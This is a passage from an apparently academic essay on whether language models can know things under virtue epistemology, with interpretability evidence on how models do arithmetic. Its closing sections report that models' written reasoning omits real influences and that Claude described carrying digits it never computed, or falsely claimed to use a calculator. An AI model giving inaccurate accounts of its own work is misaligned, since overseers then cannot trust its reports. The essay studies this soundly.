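However, something inside the network may aim at accuracy even if its output does not. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more offspring, but the heart's function is to pump blood, because that is how hearts helped animals survive and reproduce. If training produced a mechanism for column addition because correct sums make it easier to predict receipts and textbooks, then adding correctly is that mechanism's function. A stored link between France and Paris could likewise have the function of representing France's capital accurately. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, warn against the *redescription fallacy*, which moves from the premise that a model's pretraining minimised prediction error to the conclusion that the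 model only predicts tokens. They point out that the objective that shaped a system does not fully describe what the system does.

A model might contain accurate information about digestion and still output the myth that swallowed gum stays in the stomach for years, because the preceding text reads like a conversation between people who believe it. For Sosa, knowledge depends on whether the belief is apt, and the model's inner state is a better candidate for a belief than its output is.

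Reinforcement learning on checked answers strengthens the case for truth as the aim of the output as well. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents and the bat costs $1.05. If most of the training text gave the popular answer, pretraining would favour it. A program that checks the arithmetic rejects 10 cents however many people have written it. Training then strengthens whatever led the model to 5 cents, so correctness plays the role that flies played for the frog.

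When OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, it admitted, in a passage Titus quotes, that during reinforcement learning "there is currently no source of truth". A checker is a source of truth for the problems it covers, though its coverage may be imperfect. A program can pass every test and still fail on other inputs, and a model that reaches 5 cents by bad reasoning gets the same reward as one that does the algebra. So one could say that the answer's aim is only to pass the check. For sums, where the check is exact, passing and being correct always coincided during training, so we can't tell from the training history whether the answer's function is to pass or to be correct. We can tell from the developers' purpose, because they chose the check to detect correct answers and would presumably replace it if it didn't.

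There is no such program for many questions, such as why a war began, whether the narrator of a novel is lying, or whether a particular pain needs a doctor. Someone could write an answer key for questions about chewing gum, but training would then favour the truth only where the key was right. Without a program or a key, the model depends on text and ratings, and the case for truth as its aim is weaker, though it may not disappear. If training on sums and code strengthens a habit of looking for mistakes before answering, that habit's function is to get things right, and it keeps that function when the question is about a war. Similarly, our eyes are still for seeing when we read, even though they did not evolve for reading. How well such habits carry over to other subjects is an empirical question.

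### What a model without judgment could have

Sosa distinguishes *judgment* from mental states that only aim at accuracy. In *Judgment and Agency*, he describes judgment as affirming something in an attempt to be right aptly, which means through competence and not just by chance. A pub quiz contestant who has no idea when a battle took place may name a year because a blank scores nothing. She is trying to be right, but not to be right through competence, so her guess is not a judgment even if it is correct. *Sosa's Epistemology in Perspective* explains that he regards judgment as a special case of intentional action.

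On Sosa's account, a system without intentions makes no judgments, so it can't have the higher grade of knowledge he builds on judgment, in which a person's own sound assessment of the risk of error guides her to the right answer. It could still have functional beliefs, and these can be apt, which is enough for animal knowledge.

People usually make judgments when they stop to answer a question, and chatbots mostly answer questions. Yet a chatbot with only functional beliefs would answer "Paris" in something like the way a person steps round a chair while thinking about something else. In both cases the behaviour fits the information, but nobody has considered whether the information is correct. Sosa does not draw this conclusion about chatbots, though it seems to follow from his distinction if they lack intentions.

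The distinction also helps with an objection in Broersen's *The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots* (2025). He thinks that believing something involves a mental act of committing oneself to its truth despite uncertainty, and that it is hard to attribute either the commitment or the hesitation to a language model. That is a fair description of judgment, but it doesn't fit functional belief. Most people believe the floor ahead of them is solid without having hesitated or committed themselves to it. If Broersen is right about commitment, models have no judgments, but they might still have functional beliefs.

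Another part of Broersen's argument also threatens the claim that chatbots have functional beliefs. He argues that chatbots learn to tell the truth as one more pattern in text, built on simpler patterns. A model that has learned grammar may still produce "the colour of that tree leaf is slow". Once it has learned which concepts go together, it will avoid that sentence, but it may still produce "leaves are usually orange". Learning from texts that are mostly true then makes "green" more likely than "orange". Broersen allows that chatbots have knowledge in a pragmatic sense, much as a book does, but he denies that they use it as a basis for what they say. If he is right, the comparison with stepping round a chair fails, because a functional belief has to guide behaviour and the knowledge he allows chatbots does not.

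### Whether meaning explains the answers

Titus has developed a similar doubt in more detail, starting from virtue epistemology. In "Competence to Know" (2015), published under the name Lisa Miracchi, she reverses Sosa's order of explanation. Sosa defines knowledge in terms of belief, truth and competence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Titus is among the philosophers who start with competences *to know* and then understand belief as potentially defective knowledge. If we extend her theory to language models, it suggests that we would have to show that a model's competence was a competence to know in the first place. We couldn't first establish a competence to output truths and then count its successes as knowledge.

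She turned to machines in *A Competence Framework for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2019), which is about building an artificial agent with a mind in the same sense as humans and animals. She observes that AI research had concentrated on tools and applications for decades. She sets out three requirements for a framework to guide the more ambitious project, and argues that existing research did not adequately meet them.

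Her later paper on ChatGPT proposes a necessary condition for understanding language, the *Functioning Criterion*. If a system understands language, the meanings of its internal states must causally explain how it works. It isn't enough for those states to carry information. A tree's rings carry information about its age, but the tree doesn't use them to track its age. Titus thinks that language models probably fail this condition, and that a simpler explanation, the *Statistical Hypothesis*, accounts for what they do. People use words meaningfully, so the meanings of words are strongly correlated with where the words occur. A system that tracks only where words occur will therefore produce text that looks meaningful.

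One of Titus's examples is the Linda problem, which describes a philosophy graduate named Linda who cares deeply about social justice. People tend to judge that Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Three older language models, which represented words as lists of numbers, gave the same wrong answer. Bhatia suggested that human judgments of this kind might depend on similar representations. Titus replies that descriptions like Linda's tend to occur near the word "feminist" and not near "bank teller", which is enough to explain the models' answer without supposing that they represent what a feminist is.

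She finds the same pattern in later models. InstructGPT scored about twice as high as GPT-3 on a test of truthfulness, but she attributes nearly all of the gain to replies such as "I have no comment" where the model would otherwise have been wrong. She takes this to suggest that the new training merely blocked some outputs and did not teach the model to reason toward the truth. Her reading is reasonable, although a model that withholds mostly wrong answers must be responding to something that correlates with being wrong.

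The Statistical Hypothesis is most convincing where word statistics provide a simple explanation, as they do for Linda, and less convincing for addition. If a model reliably adds pairs of numbers that nobody has written down together, its success can't be explained by which numbers occur near each other, and any pattern in the text that would explain it is close to being the rule of addition. Titus accepts that researchers could settle the matter by altering a network's internal states and seeing whether a causal model based on meanings predicts the results better than one based on word statistics. When she wrote the paper in 2023, nobody had published such a causal analysis of ChatGPT, so her conclusion was partly about missing evidence.

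Cappelen and Dever would reject the supposition that language models lack intentions, and with it the conclusion that models can't make judgments. They start from an observation they consider obvious, that ChatGPT understands our questions and answers them. They argue that if something keeps giving right answers to different questions about a subject, it must know things about that subject, and that whatever knows something also believes it. They add that answering is an action, and that whatever acts has intentions. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) describes their book as unusual because it defends a broad range of mental capacities, leaving consciousness aside, whereas most writers argue about particular ones.

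They defend the step from answers to knowledge by pointing to exams, which make sense only if correct answers are evidence of what students know. Accepting the inference for students but rejecting it for chatbots, without giving a reason, is special pleading. And if a chatbot's correct answers didn't come from knowledge, they say, its success would look like an unexplained fluke. They claim that correct answers are strong evidence of knowledge, not a guarantee of it, so imaginary counterexamples such as Blockhead don't undermine their argument.

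Correct answers can come from something other than knowledge or luck. The estimator's record with two-digit sums isn't luck, but it doesn't come from a competence to add. Exams work for students because we know roughly how students arrive at right answers, and even then teachers watch for cheating. A chatbot's correct answers are evidence too, but weaker evidence than a student's until we know more about how the chatbot produces them.

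Cappelen and Dever would answer that we can recognise a mind without knowing how it works. We don't examine people's brains before deciding that they believe things, and we almost never mistake a mindless object, such as a pavement, for a thinker. Titus thinks our record with machines is poor. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from 1966, provoked strong reactions from its users, though few people would now say that it understood anything. She adds that with other people we have more evidence than their words, since they are built much as we are and we know from our own case that we think. Titus's argument is stronger, because our success with pavements tells us little about how well we would judge a machine that produces fluent text, and ELIZA is a much closer comparison.

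Even if Titus is right that language models understand nothing, some of their performances can be apt. A system can do column addition without understanding numbers, just as a heart can pump blood without understanding circulation. But an apt *belief* that Paris is the capital of France has to be about Paris. If meanings play no part in producing the model's answer, it is hard to see what in the model could be that belief.

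## Whether a non-agent can earn epistemic credit

Suppose a model's answer "Paris" is apt, and something in the model counts as a belief that Paris is the capital of France. Someone might still object that the model can't deserve credit because it isn't an agent. We give credit to archers and students, but a language model may be no more an agent than a thermometer is. If the credit thesis is true and only agents can earn credit, a model that isn't an agent knows nothing, however competent it is.

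### Attributability and praise

Riggs uses "credit" to mean attributability, not praise. In *The Cake Theory of Credit*, Hirvelä and Lasonen-Aarnio quote a 2002 passage in which he distinguishes a knower from someone who stumbles on the truth by how far the person's "abilities, powers, and skills are causally responsible" for their believing the truth. Riggs mentions abilities there, but not good motives or effort.

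Hirvelä and Lasonen-Aarnio note that we can properly praise or blame people only for what they are responsible for, so praise presupposes attributability. Attributability doesn't require that praise be appropriate, so a language model's answers may be attributable to it even if it is silly to praise it.

Praise also varies with the standard we apply. Hirvelä and Lasonen-Aarnio point out that someone could praise a murder as a perfect murder while condemning the murderer. Similarly, chess commentators who call an engine's move brilliant mean that it is brilliant as a chess move. Machines can receive praise of that kind, but a machine that cares about nothing can't deserve the admiration we give someone for caring about getting things right.

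### A thermometer, a chess engine and a small child

One could reply that even attributability needs an agent, since Riggs has persons in mind. To assess this reply, we need to know what an agent has that a machine lacks. Four candidates are a motive, responsibility, control, and ownership of the success.

We can test each proposed requirement on a thermometer that correctly reads 20 degrees, a chess engine that correctly evaluates a position as winning for White, and a two-year-old who sees that her cup is on the table. The child knows where her cup is, and a theory that implies otherwise would need strong support. So knowledge probably doesn't require anything she lacks.

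Zagzebski's theory requires a motive for truth. The thermometer and the engine have no such motive, but it isn't clear that the child has one either, since she wants her cup rather than the truth about it. Zagzebski could say that the child looks, as a truth-loving person would. But the engine also examines the opponent's best replies, as a careful player would. Perhaps the child's curiosity is an early form of the love of truth, since toddlers look into boxes just to see what is inside. But her belief about the cup doesn't depend on curiosity, since she would have it even if she were bored.

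Responsibility usually means having to answer for what one does. We don't hold two-year-olds to account for jumping to conclusions, so this requirement would exclude the child too. Hirvelä and Lasonen-Aarnio suspect that Sosa has a weaker notion in mind, similar to what the philosopher Gary Watson calls attributability, as distinct from accountability. J. Adam Carter suggested to them that Sosa's assessments apply even to simple animals that we don't ordinarily hold responsible. They answered that such an animal could still be responsible in the sense of attributability. If that is right, responsibility in the weaker sense is the same as attributability and gives no further reason to exclude machines.

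The engine has more control than the child. It can search further when a position is complicated, and it revises its evaluation when it finds a better reply. The child can't help believing that the cup is there once she has seen it, and an adult couldn't either. Requiring control would therefore exclude much of what people know by perception.

Ownership requires the success to come from something in the performer. The child passes because she used her own eyes, and the engine passes if it calculated the evaluation. The Turk, a supposed eighteenth-century chess-playing machine, fails because a human player hid inside the cabinet. The thermometer passes if the mercury has expanded to the 20-degree mark, but not if someone has painted a line there. Of the four requirements, only this one clearly admits the child. It also fits Sosa's definition, on which a competence has its basis in the performer.

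Ownership may look too easy to satisfy if even a thermometer can earn credit, but credit without belief isn't knowledge.

A more serious worry comes from Watson's work on moral responsibility, in which something is attributable to a person only if it reflects what that person values. A cruel remark is attributable to the speaker, but a sneeze is not, and a thermometer's reading is more like the sneeze. If epistemic credit works the same way, a machine without values can't earn it. However, the child's seeing her cup doesn't reflect her values either, nor does most of what adults perceive and remember. Virtue reliabilists treat perception and memory as central cases of knowledge, so they can't adopt Watson's notion unchanged. Virtue responsibilists can, but they then need a separate account of how perception gives us knowledge.

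### Belief "motivated only by truthfulness"

In *Defining Knowledge*, Constanza Fierro and four colleagues turn the motive requirement into a definition for language models. They call the result *v-knowledge*, with "v" for virtue. A model v-knows that p if and only if:

- p is true;
- the model believes p, meaning that it assigns p high confidence compared with the alternatives;
- the model's cause for believing p is "motivated only by truthfulness".

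The third condition follows Zagzebski, for whom intellectual virtues aim at truth, rather than Sosa. An appendix quotes Sosa's 1991 description of a virtue as a quality that helps to "maximize one's surplus of truth over error", but a quality can do that without any motive, as good eyesight does. A definition built on Sosa's description would replace the third condition with one about competence.

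The word "only" also makes the condition stricter than most people's idea of knowledge. A medical student who learns the bones of the hand just to pass an exam still knows them.

Fierro and colleagues consider it an open question how to test a model for acts of intellectual virtue, but they suggest some approaches. If an answer depends on the training text, researchers could trace it to passages that contain the fact and then show that the model knows those passages are reliable. They could show this with a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that tries to distinguish reliable from unreliable text using the network's internal numbers. If the answer depends on a trustworthy document in the prompt, researchers could examine the network's workings to confirm that it used the document. Fierro and colleagues also suggest separating the mechanisms by which a model recalls a fact from those by which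 it guesses. They try out three of their other definitions by asking Meta's Llama-3 about platypuses, but they give no such example for v-knowledge.

These tests could detect a disposition to rely on good sources, along with answers that result from it, which is much closer to Sosa's competence than to Zagzebski's virtue. They would not detect a motive, since a cynical journalist who cares only about sales can still tell reliable sources from unreliable ones. The first test is also circular as it stands, because it checks whether a model knows one thing by checking whether it *knows* that its sources are reliable. We could avoid the circle by testing only whether the model distinguishes good sources from bad ones and answers accordingly.

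The same paper reports a survey of 105 people, about 53 of them philosophers and 38 computer scientists, recruited through mailing lists and personal contacts. The respondents read a fictional story in which a scientist proves that Francis Bacon wrote *Hamlet*, and rated informal versions of five definitions of knowledge from 1 (complete disagreement) to 5 (complete agreement). The virtue version got a 4 or 5 from 62 percent of the philosophers and 57 percent of the computer scientists. Justified true belief did equally well among the computer scientists, but only 47 percent of the philosophers gave it a 4 or 5. The respondents never rated the formal definition, so the result shows sympathy for linking knowledge with virtue but doesn't show agreement that a knower's only motive must be truthfulness.

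The survey also asked whether language models have knowledge now and whether they could have it in theory. The remaining respondents were undecided, thought the question unclear or gave some other answer.

| Group and question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophers: models know now | 11% | 54% |
| Philosophers: models could know in theory | 24% | 33% |
| Computer scientists: models know now | 34% | 31% |
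| Computer scientists: models could know in theory | 55% | 21% |

The philosophers were clearly more sceptical. Among the computer scientists, the gap between 34 and 31 percent is about one person. The survey's date isn't given, but the paper was online by early October 2024, so the answers about "now" concern models at least two years old. The answers about what is possible in theory should be less dated. Only 22 percent of the philosophers and 7 percent of the computer scientists denied that non-human entities can know things, although the question was deliberately ambiguous and some respondents may have been thinking of animals.

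### Imitating a virtuous knower

The fullest defence of the motive requirement for machines is Zharov's *Turing Test as an Epistemological Trap* (2026), written in Russian. The paper criticises Alan Turing's proposal to call a machine intelligent if a judge can't distinguish it from a person in conversation. Zharov argues that passing the test shows only that a machine can imitate a knower. He considers the reply that future models could learn to admit ignorance and to stand by a well-supported answer under pressure, but he thinks they would still differ from virtuous knowers in motive, transparency and responsibility.

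A model's training doesn't prove that it can't say "I don't know" out of love of truth, as a virtuous person does. Developers train models to say it so that they make fewer errors, but how someone acquired a disposition doesn't settle what motivates them now. Parents teach honesty with approval and scolding, and some of their children grow up to value the truth for its own sake. This doesn't show that a model could come to value the truth.

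Zharov says a virtuous knower is transparent, meaning that we can ask for its reasons and get the real ones. A model asked for its reasons generates more text, which need not describe how it reached the answer. He cites experiments by Miles Turpin and colleagues in which models' written reasoning often omitted factors that had influenced their answers. These results are a good reason to distrust a model's explanations of itself, but a weaker reason to deny that it knows anything. The two-year-old can't explain how she knows where her cup is, and adults often guess at the reasons for their own beliefs.

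Zharov compares a model's responsibility to that of a thermostat, which works well or badly by a standard it can't apply to itself. If a user corrects a model's mistake, the model typically apologises and gives the right answer, but the next user who asks the same question is just as likely to get the same mistake. That fairly describes a model whose parameters stay fixed between conversations. Yet some people with severe amnesia can't retain new corrections either, and they still know the capital of France if they learned it before they became ill.

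He describes language models as "knowledge without a knower", meaning that a model contains propositions but no subject that holds them together in a coherent system. If he is right, there is a deeper problem, because it is hard to say whose competence an answer could manifest. His evidence is that models contradict themselves when the context changes. People contradict themselves too, so the objection depends on how inconsistent a single knower can be and how inconsistent models are.

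Zharov names both Sosa and Zagzebski as sources for his approach, but his argument about imitation depends on Zagzebski's account. What Sosa calls animal knowledge requires neither a love of truth nor an ability to give reasons, so a reader who accepts his account can grant all three differences and still ask whether the model's answer is apt.

### What the coffee machine shows

Zagzebski uses her coffee example to argue that knowledge must be more than true belief from a reliable source. The coffee machine stands for any such source, including a person's eyesight, so the example does not provide a shorter argument against crediting machines. If it showed that machines can't earn credit, it would also show that a person can't earn credit for seeing.

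Value and credit can also differ in the coffee case. If one machine makes a good cup of coffee, and another is broken and produces brown water that a waiter secretly replaces with an identical good cup from the kitchen, the two cups are worth the same. But only the first is attributable to the machine that seemed to make it. Sosa gives an example of credit without value, in which a murderer's shot is creditable to him as a shot even though it is a terrible crime. So Zagzebski's example supports the claim that reliability alone adds no value, but not the claim that machines earn no credit.

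The example is still a problem for anyone who accepts the credit thesis on the grounds that it explains why knowledge is valuable. Sosa and Greco hold that knowledge is an achievement and that achievements are valuable in themselves. If a machine's successes lack that value, either they aren't achievements or not all achievements are valuable in themselves.

Kieval takes up this problem in *Artificial achievements* (2023), using the example of AlphaGo, a program that in 2016 beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, still singles out AlphaGo's Move 37 as creative, though he heads Google DeepMind, which built the program, and so is not a neutral judge. Kieval argues that the victory has the essential features of an achievement, as the philosopher Gwen Bradford defines them, and that it is directly attributable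 to AlphaGo. He stresses that such systems often succeed through novel processes that even their designers can't decipher. That is a good reason not to give the designers all the credit for particular moves.

Bradford's definition of achievement is hard to apply to a machine. She defines an achievement as the result of a difficult process that someone competently causes. She explains difficulty in terms of effort, and it is unclear whether a program makes an effort. Running it on more processors doesn't obviously make it try harder. Competent causation, roughly, requires enough justified true beliefs about how one's activity brings about the result. We therefore can't cite AlphaGo's victory as an achievement in Bradford's sense to show that a machine without beliefs could earn credit. The victory fits Sosa's and Greco's notion of achievement much more easily.

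Kieval also raises the possibility that AlphaGo's achievement is worthless as an achievement. Bradford traces the intrinsic value of achievements to the exercise of distinctively human capacities, which AlphaGo lacks. If we extend the idea to knowledge, we can infer from Kieval's argument that a model might know that Paris is the capital of France even though its knowing is no more valuable than its merely being right. Someone who thinks that all knowledge has extra value would say that this isn't knowledge. It seems better to limit the claim about value to human knowers than to deny knowledge to everything else, because a dog can know where it buried a bone, and few people would take that back on learning that the dog's knowledge had no special value.

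### Experts, authorities and a separate concept

In *Experts or Authorities?*, Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024) argue that AI systems can't be experts because they lack the understanding and intellectual abilities that expertise requires. According to *New Publication*, a notice from the University of Zurich's Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine, the paper draws on virtue epistemology to conclude that AI can have at most a weak kind of authority, and only in certain contexts. Ferrario and colleagues think that a person who successfully makes an AI system part of their own thinking can form a hybrid agent with it. They think this hybrid agent can be both an expert and an authority, and they consider it the proper object of trust.

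But one can know something without being an expert. Most people who know that Paris is the capital of France couldn't teach a course on French geography. So even if Ferrario and colleagues are right about expertise, a model could still have ordinary knowledge of particular facts. Their idea of a hybrid agent does suggest that some credit belongs to the user and the model together, especially when the user checks the answer.

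Authority is also separate from credit. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, defend the analogy between AI and human experts against a recent critic. They say the analogy is meant to show that AI can be a source of authority and trust, not that AI is an expert. They add that AI may be a new kind of case, in which a scientific instrument can also be an expert. We can already trust a good thermometer, so having reason to trust a model doesn't show that the model knows anything.

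Another response is to introduce a new concept instead of arguing about the word "know". The philosopher L. A. Paul has proposed a distinct concept of knowledge for language models. Krzanowski and Lipińska (2026), in *The Epistemological AI Turn*, argue that ascribing human-like knowledge to language models, which in their view have no beliefs or justification, is a category mistake. They instead use "knowledgeS", short for simulated knowledge, for the structured text that models produce in response to complex tasks. The survey respondents were split on whether knowledge needs separate definitions for humans and non-humans. Among the philosophers, 33 percent said it did and 30 percent said it didn't, compared with 44 and 34 percent among the computer scientists.

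A new term can prevent confusion, but "structured response" doesn't separate true answers from false ones, or competent answers from lucky guesses, as "know" does. Both "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and "Sydney is the capital of Australia" can be structured responses. If we adopted the term, we would still want to know which of a model's outputs were correct because of its own ability. Budding's notion of tacit knowledge is more useful here because it depends on the mechanism that produces the answers.

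Krzanowski and Lipińska also doubt that virtue epistemology can apply to machines, because we would have to redefine what it means for a system to be virtuous. This is true of Zagzebski's virtues but much less so of Sosa's, which include memory and perception. Krzanowski and Lipińska themselves note that, on a theory based on reliable processes, animals and machines could have knowledge.

### The sense of credit that knowledge needs

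Praise is the wrong sense of credit for defining knowledge, because praiseworthiness is neither sufficient nor necessary for knowledge. If Mary, in Zagzebski's example, had called out to the man in the chair and her husband's brother had answered in a very similar voice, we might praise her for being unusually careful, but she still wouldn't know that her husband was in the room. The child who glances at the table knows where her cup is but deserves no praise.

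Attributability explains both cases. The child is right because of her eyesight, but Mary's being right isn't attributable to her eyesight or her care, because what made her belief true was a man she couldn't see. A follower of Zagzebski can accept this and still hold that knowledge requires a motive for truth. On that view, models that lack the motive would know nothing, but it would also be hard to explain how the bored two-year-old knows where her cup is.

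So if a language model has beliefs at all, whether it deserves credit for "Paris" depends on whether something in the model explains why the answer is correct, as the child's eyesight explains why she is right about the cup. We can ask this without first deciding whether the model is an agent in any richer sense.

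## What the inner workings show about correct answers

We credit the child's eyesight because we know a lot about how eyes work and when they fail. We know much less about language models, but researchers can examine them more thoroughly than anyone can examine a child. In work called *mechanistic interpretability*, they can read every number inside a network, repeat a computation, and change one thing at a time to see the effect. The results are evidence about which competence, if any, an answer manifests. This connection to competence is mostly an inference, since few of the researchers discuss virtue epistemology.

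### Testing a mechanism by changing it

Finding information inside a network doesn't show that the network uses it. A network might represent the fact that 36 + 59 needs a carry and still get 95 from a stored list. So researchers propose a mechanism, predict how altering it would change the answer, and then alter it to test the prediction.

One way to do this is to disable part of the network, for example by setting its output to zero. Another is *activation patching*, which replaces a component's output with the output it produced for a different problem. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) gave models problems such as 226 − 68, whose answer is 158, and patched in a component's output from another problem, such as 21 + 17. If the probability of 158 falls and that of 38 rises, the answer depends on information that the component carries.

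A swap is usually better evidence of manifestation than a knock-out. Suppose a calculator's worn chip overheats when it carries, and by luck this leaves the right answer, 95, on the display. If we disable the carry, the chip stays cool and the calculator displays 85, as a healthy column adder would with its carry disabled. The knock-out shows that the right answer depended on the carry, but it doesn't show whether the answer manifested the ability to add or was an accidental effect of it.

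Suppose we leave the carry alone and change the 6 in 36 to a 7 inside the mechanism. The healthy adder displays 96, while the faulty one still overheats and displays whatever digits are left in the chip. If changing a mechanism's internal values changes the answer as the rule of addition predicts, the mechanism is very probably producing the answer itself and not just triggering something else that does. This is strong evidence, though not proof, that the answer manifests the ability to add.

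### A small network that learned to add

The best-understood case is a tiny network built for one task. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer, a much smaller relative of today's language models, to add modulo 113. This is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock, so 100 + 20 makes 7. They trained the network on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

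During roughly the first 1,400 passes through the training pairs, the network memorised their answers but did badly on new pairs. From about pass 1,400 to pass 9,400, it formed a second mechanism that could add any pair, though its accuracy on new pairs barely changed. From about pass 9,400 to pass 14,000, it lost the memorised answers, and its accuracy on new pairs rose suddenly to nearly 100 percent. Researchers call this delayed jump *grokking*. Nanda and colleagues attribute the loss of the memorised answers to *weight decay*, a pressure in training that keeps the network's weights small. The adding mechanism needed smaller weights than the memorised answers did. The networks did not grok without weight decay or something similar.

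The adding mechanism uses trigonometry. The network represents each number as an angle on a circle, and adding two numbers means adding their angles. It does this with a standard identity, in which *w* sets how far round the circle each step of 1 goes:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

It then gives every possible answer *c* a score that is approximately a weighted sum of five waves:

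score(*c*) ≈ Σ αₖ cos(*w*ₖ(*a* + *b* − *c*)), where *w*ₖ = 2π*k*/113 and *k* = 14, 35, 41, 42, 52

For 100 + 20, the right answer is 7, and *a* + *b* − *c* is 113. That is a whole number of turns for every wave, so each cosine is 1 and, if we weight the waves equally, the score is 5. For the wrong answer 8, the cosines are about 0.71, −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97, which add up to about −1.97. One wave wouldn't be enough, because for any single *k* two wrong answers have a cosine of about 0.998, very close to the right answer's 1. With five waves, a wrong answer that has a cosine near 1 on one wave generally has a much lower cosine on the others.

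Nanda and colleagues tested this account by altering the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the network's scores made its predictions much worse, and removing all five reduced them to chance. Keeping only the five frequencies slightly improved its predictions. They also replaced the activity of 433 of the network's 512 neurons (its small computing units) with values calculated from trigonometric formulas, and the network's accuracy didn't change.

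The study shows that the same correct answer can manifest different competences at different times. If 100 + 20 (modulo 113) is one of the training pairs, the network gets the answer, 7, from memory after 1,000 passes and by addition after 14,000. It kept getting its training pairs right between those points, so its answers to them alone would not have revealed the change.

In the middle of training, the model had both mechanisms, recall and addition. If either would have been enough to produce the answer 7, it seems arbitrary to credit only one. When two people push a car that either could have moved alone, its movement manifests the strength of both. The answer is then apt both as recall and as addition, though only the ability to add would have helped with a new pair of numbers.

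Other networks solve the same problem differently. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) describes work by Zhong and colleagues, who named the method above the "clock" and found another that they called the "pizza". They also found that one network can run several algorithms in parallel. So we can't infer a network's mechanism from the task, even when the task is this simple.

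### Heuristics or an algorithm

Ordinary language models learn arithmetic from general text, and researchers disagree about how they do it. Nikankin and colleagues studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, and the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3. In Llama3-8B, they found a set of components that accounted for 96 percent of the model's performance on simple arithmetic problems. Only about 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5 percent of the layer's neurons, were needed for the right answers.

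Most of these neurons seemed to follow simple rules. For example, one neuron responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when a number falls within a certain range. For 226 − 68, many such neurons each add a little to the score of 158, until it has the highest score. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor a memorised list of problems and answers.

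Researchers tested the idea by disabling neurons. Disabling all the neurons for one kind of rule lowered accuracy on problems that fit the rule by an average of 29 percent from a starting level of 95 percent. Accuracy fell less on problems that didn't fit the rule. On individual problems, disabling the neurons whose rules applied lowered accuracy far more than disabling the same number of neurons whose rules didn't apply. In Pythia, disabling 25 relevant neurons in each layer brought accuracy close to zero.

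Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found something more like the clock. They tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5 percent right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 percent and Llama3.1-8B 98.0 percent. Inside each model, a number's representation resembled a *helix*, a shape that winds round circles while moving along a line. The circles repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. A number's position on the circle that repeats every 10 gives its last digit, and its position along the line gives its approximate size.

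Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by combining the helices for the two numbers into a helix for their sum. In GPT-J, *attention heads*, which move information between tokens, bring the two numbers together, mostly in layers 9 to 14. Layers 14 to 18 then build the helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 convert it into an answer.

Researchers tested whether GPT-J uses the helix by giving it a problem with one number changed, then restoring the original number's representation. This raised the score of the original answer by up to 8.34. Restoring only a helix fitted to the representation raised it by up to 7.21, about 86 percent as much. A polynomial curve with the same number of terms raised it by only 3.09, and a helix fitted to the numbers in a scrambled order had no effect. The helix did less well on some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, so it probably isn't the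 only way these models represent numbers.

These two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 could be reading a position on the ten-step circle, and one that responds to results between 150 and 180 could be reading a position along the line. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe the later layers as reading from the helix, and Nikankin and colleagues accept that circular representations play a part. So the models may combine numbers in a fairly orderly way and then use a collection of rules to convert the result into an answer.

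Evidence that a model uses a helix for the sum does not show that it computes that helix by the exact trigonometric identity. GPT-J gets nearly one in five sums wrong, so if it has an exact method, it applies it imprecisely. The patching experiments also used only problems that the models answer correctly, so they provide better evidence about successes than about mistakes.

Whether a mechanism counts as a "heuristic" also depends partly on the observer. Nikankin and colleagues chose the kinds of rules themselves, and they acknowledge that human categories may not match the model's. An orderly mechanism can look disorderly when analysed with the wrong tools. Earlier researchers concluded that small networks use a messier method to multiply modulo a prime than to add. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), the method looked messier because they analysed multiplication with mathematics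 suited to addition. The network examined in that paper turns multiplication into addition by treating numbers as powers of the same base and adding the exponents, as in 4 × 8 = 2² × 2³ = 2⁵.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic traced this sum in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model in everyday use that the company had released in October 2024. Their method, described in the companion paper *Circuit Tracing*, builds a *replacement model* that approximates parts of the original with units that are easier to interpret. They use it to diagram the steps that lead to an answer, then test the diagram by intervening on the original model.

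"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes two parallel paths that Claude uses to add 36 and 59. One estimates the size of the sum, and the other works out the last digit from the 6 and the 9, as if from a small table. The model combines the two results to get 95. No step corresponds to carrying a 1. But when asked how it got the answer, Claude described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

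Claude's answer and its explanation are separate performances, so one can be apt when the other isn't. The explanation is inaccurate and therefore not apt, though perhaps it manifests competence at describing how people add, since most explanations of addition in the training text describe that. But a false explanation doesn't make the answer a guess. Most people who catch a ball couldn't correctly say how they judged where it would land, but they still caught it through skill.

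The mismatch is a further reason to distrust a model's account of itself. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* describes another case that Anthropic traced, in which the model's written reasoning described using a calculator. This hid the fact that the model had guessed the answer and got it wrong.

### Whether a set of heuristics can be a competence

A model can be competent at addition even if it uses a collection of rules of thumb instead of a single algorithm. People judge distance in a similar way, using many cues, including shadows, overlap, apparent size and the difference between what the two eyes see. No single cue is always right, but we still count seeing distance as a competence.

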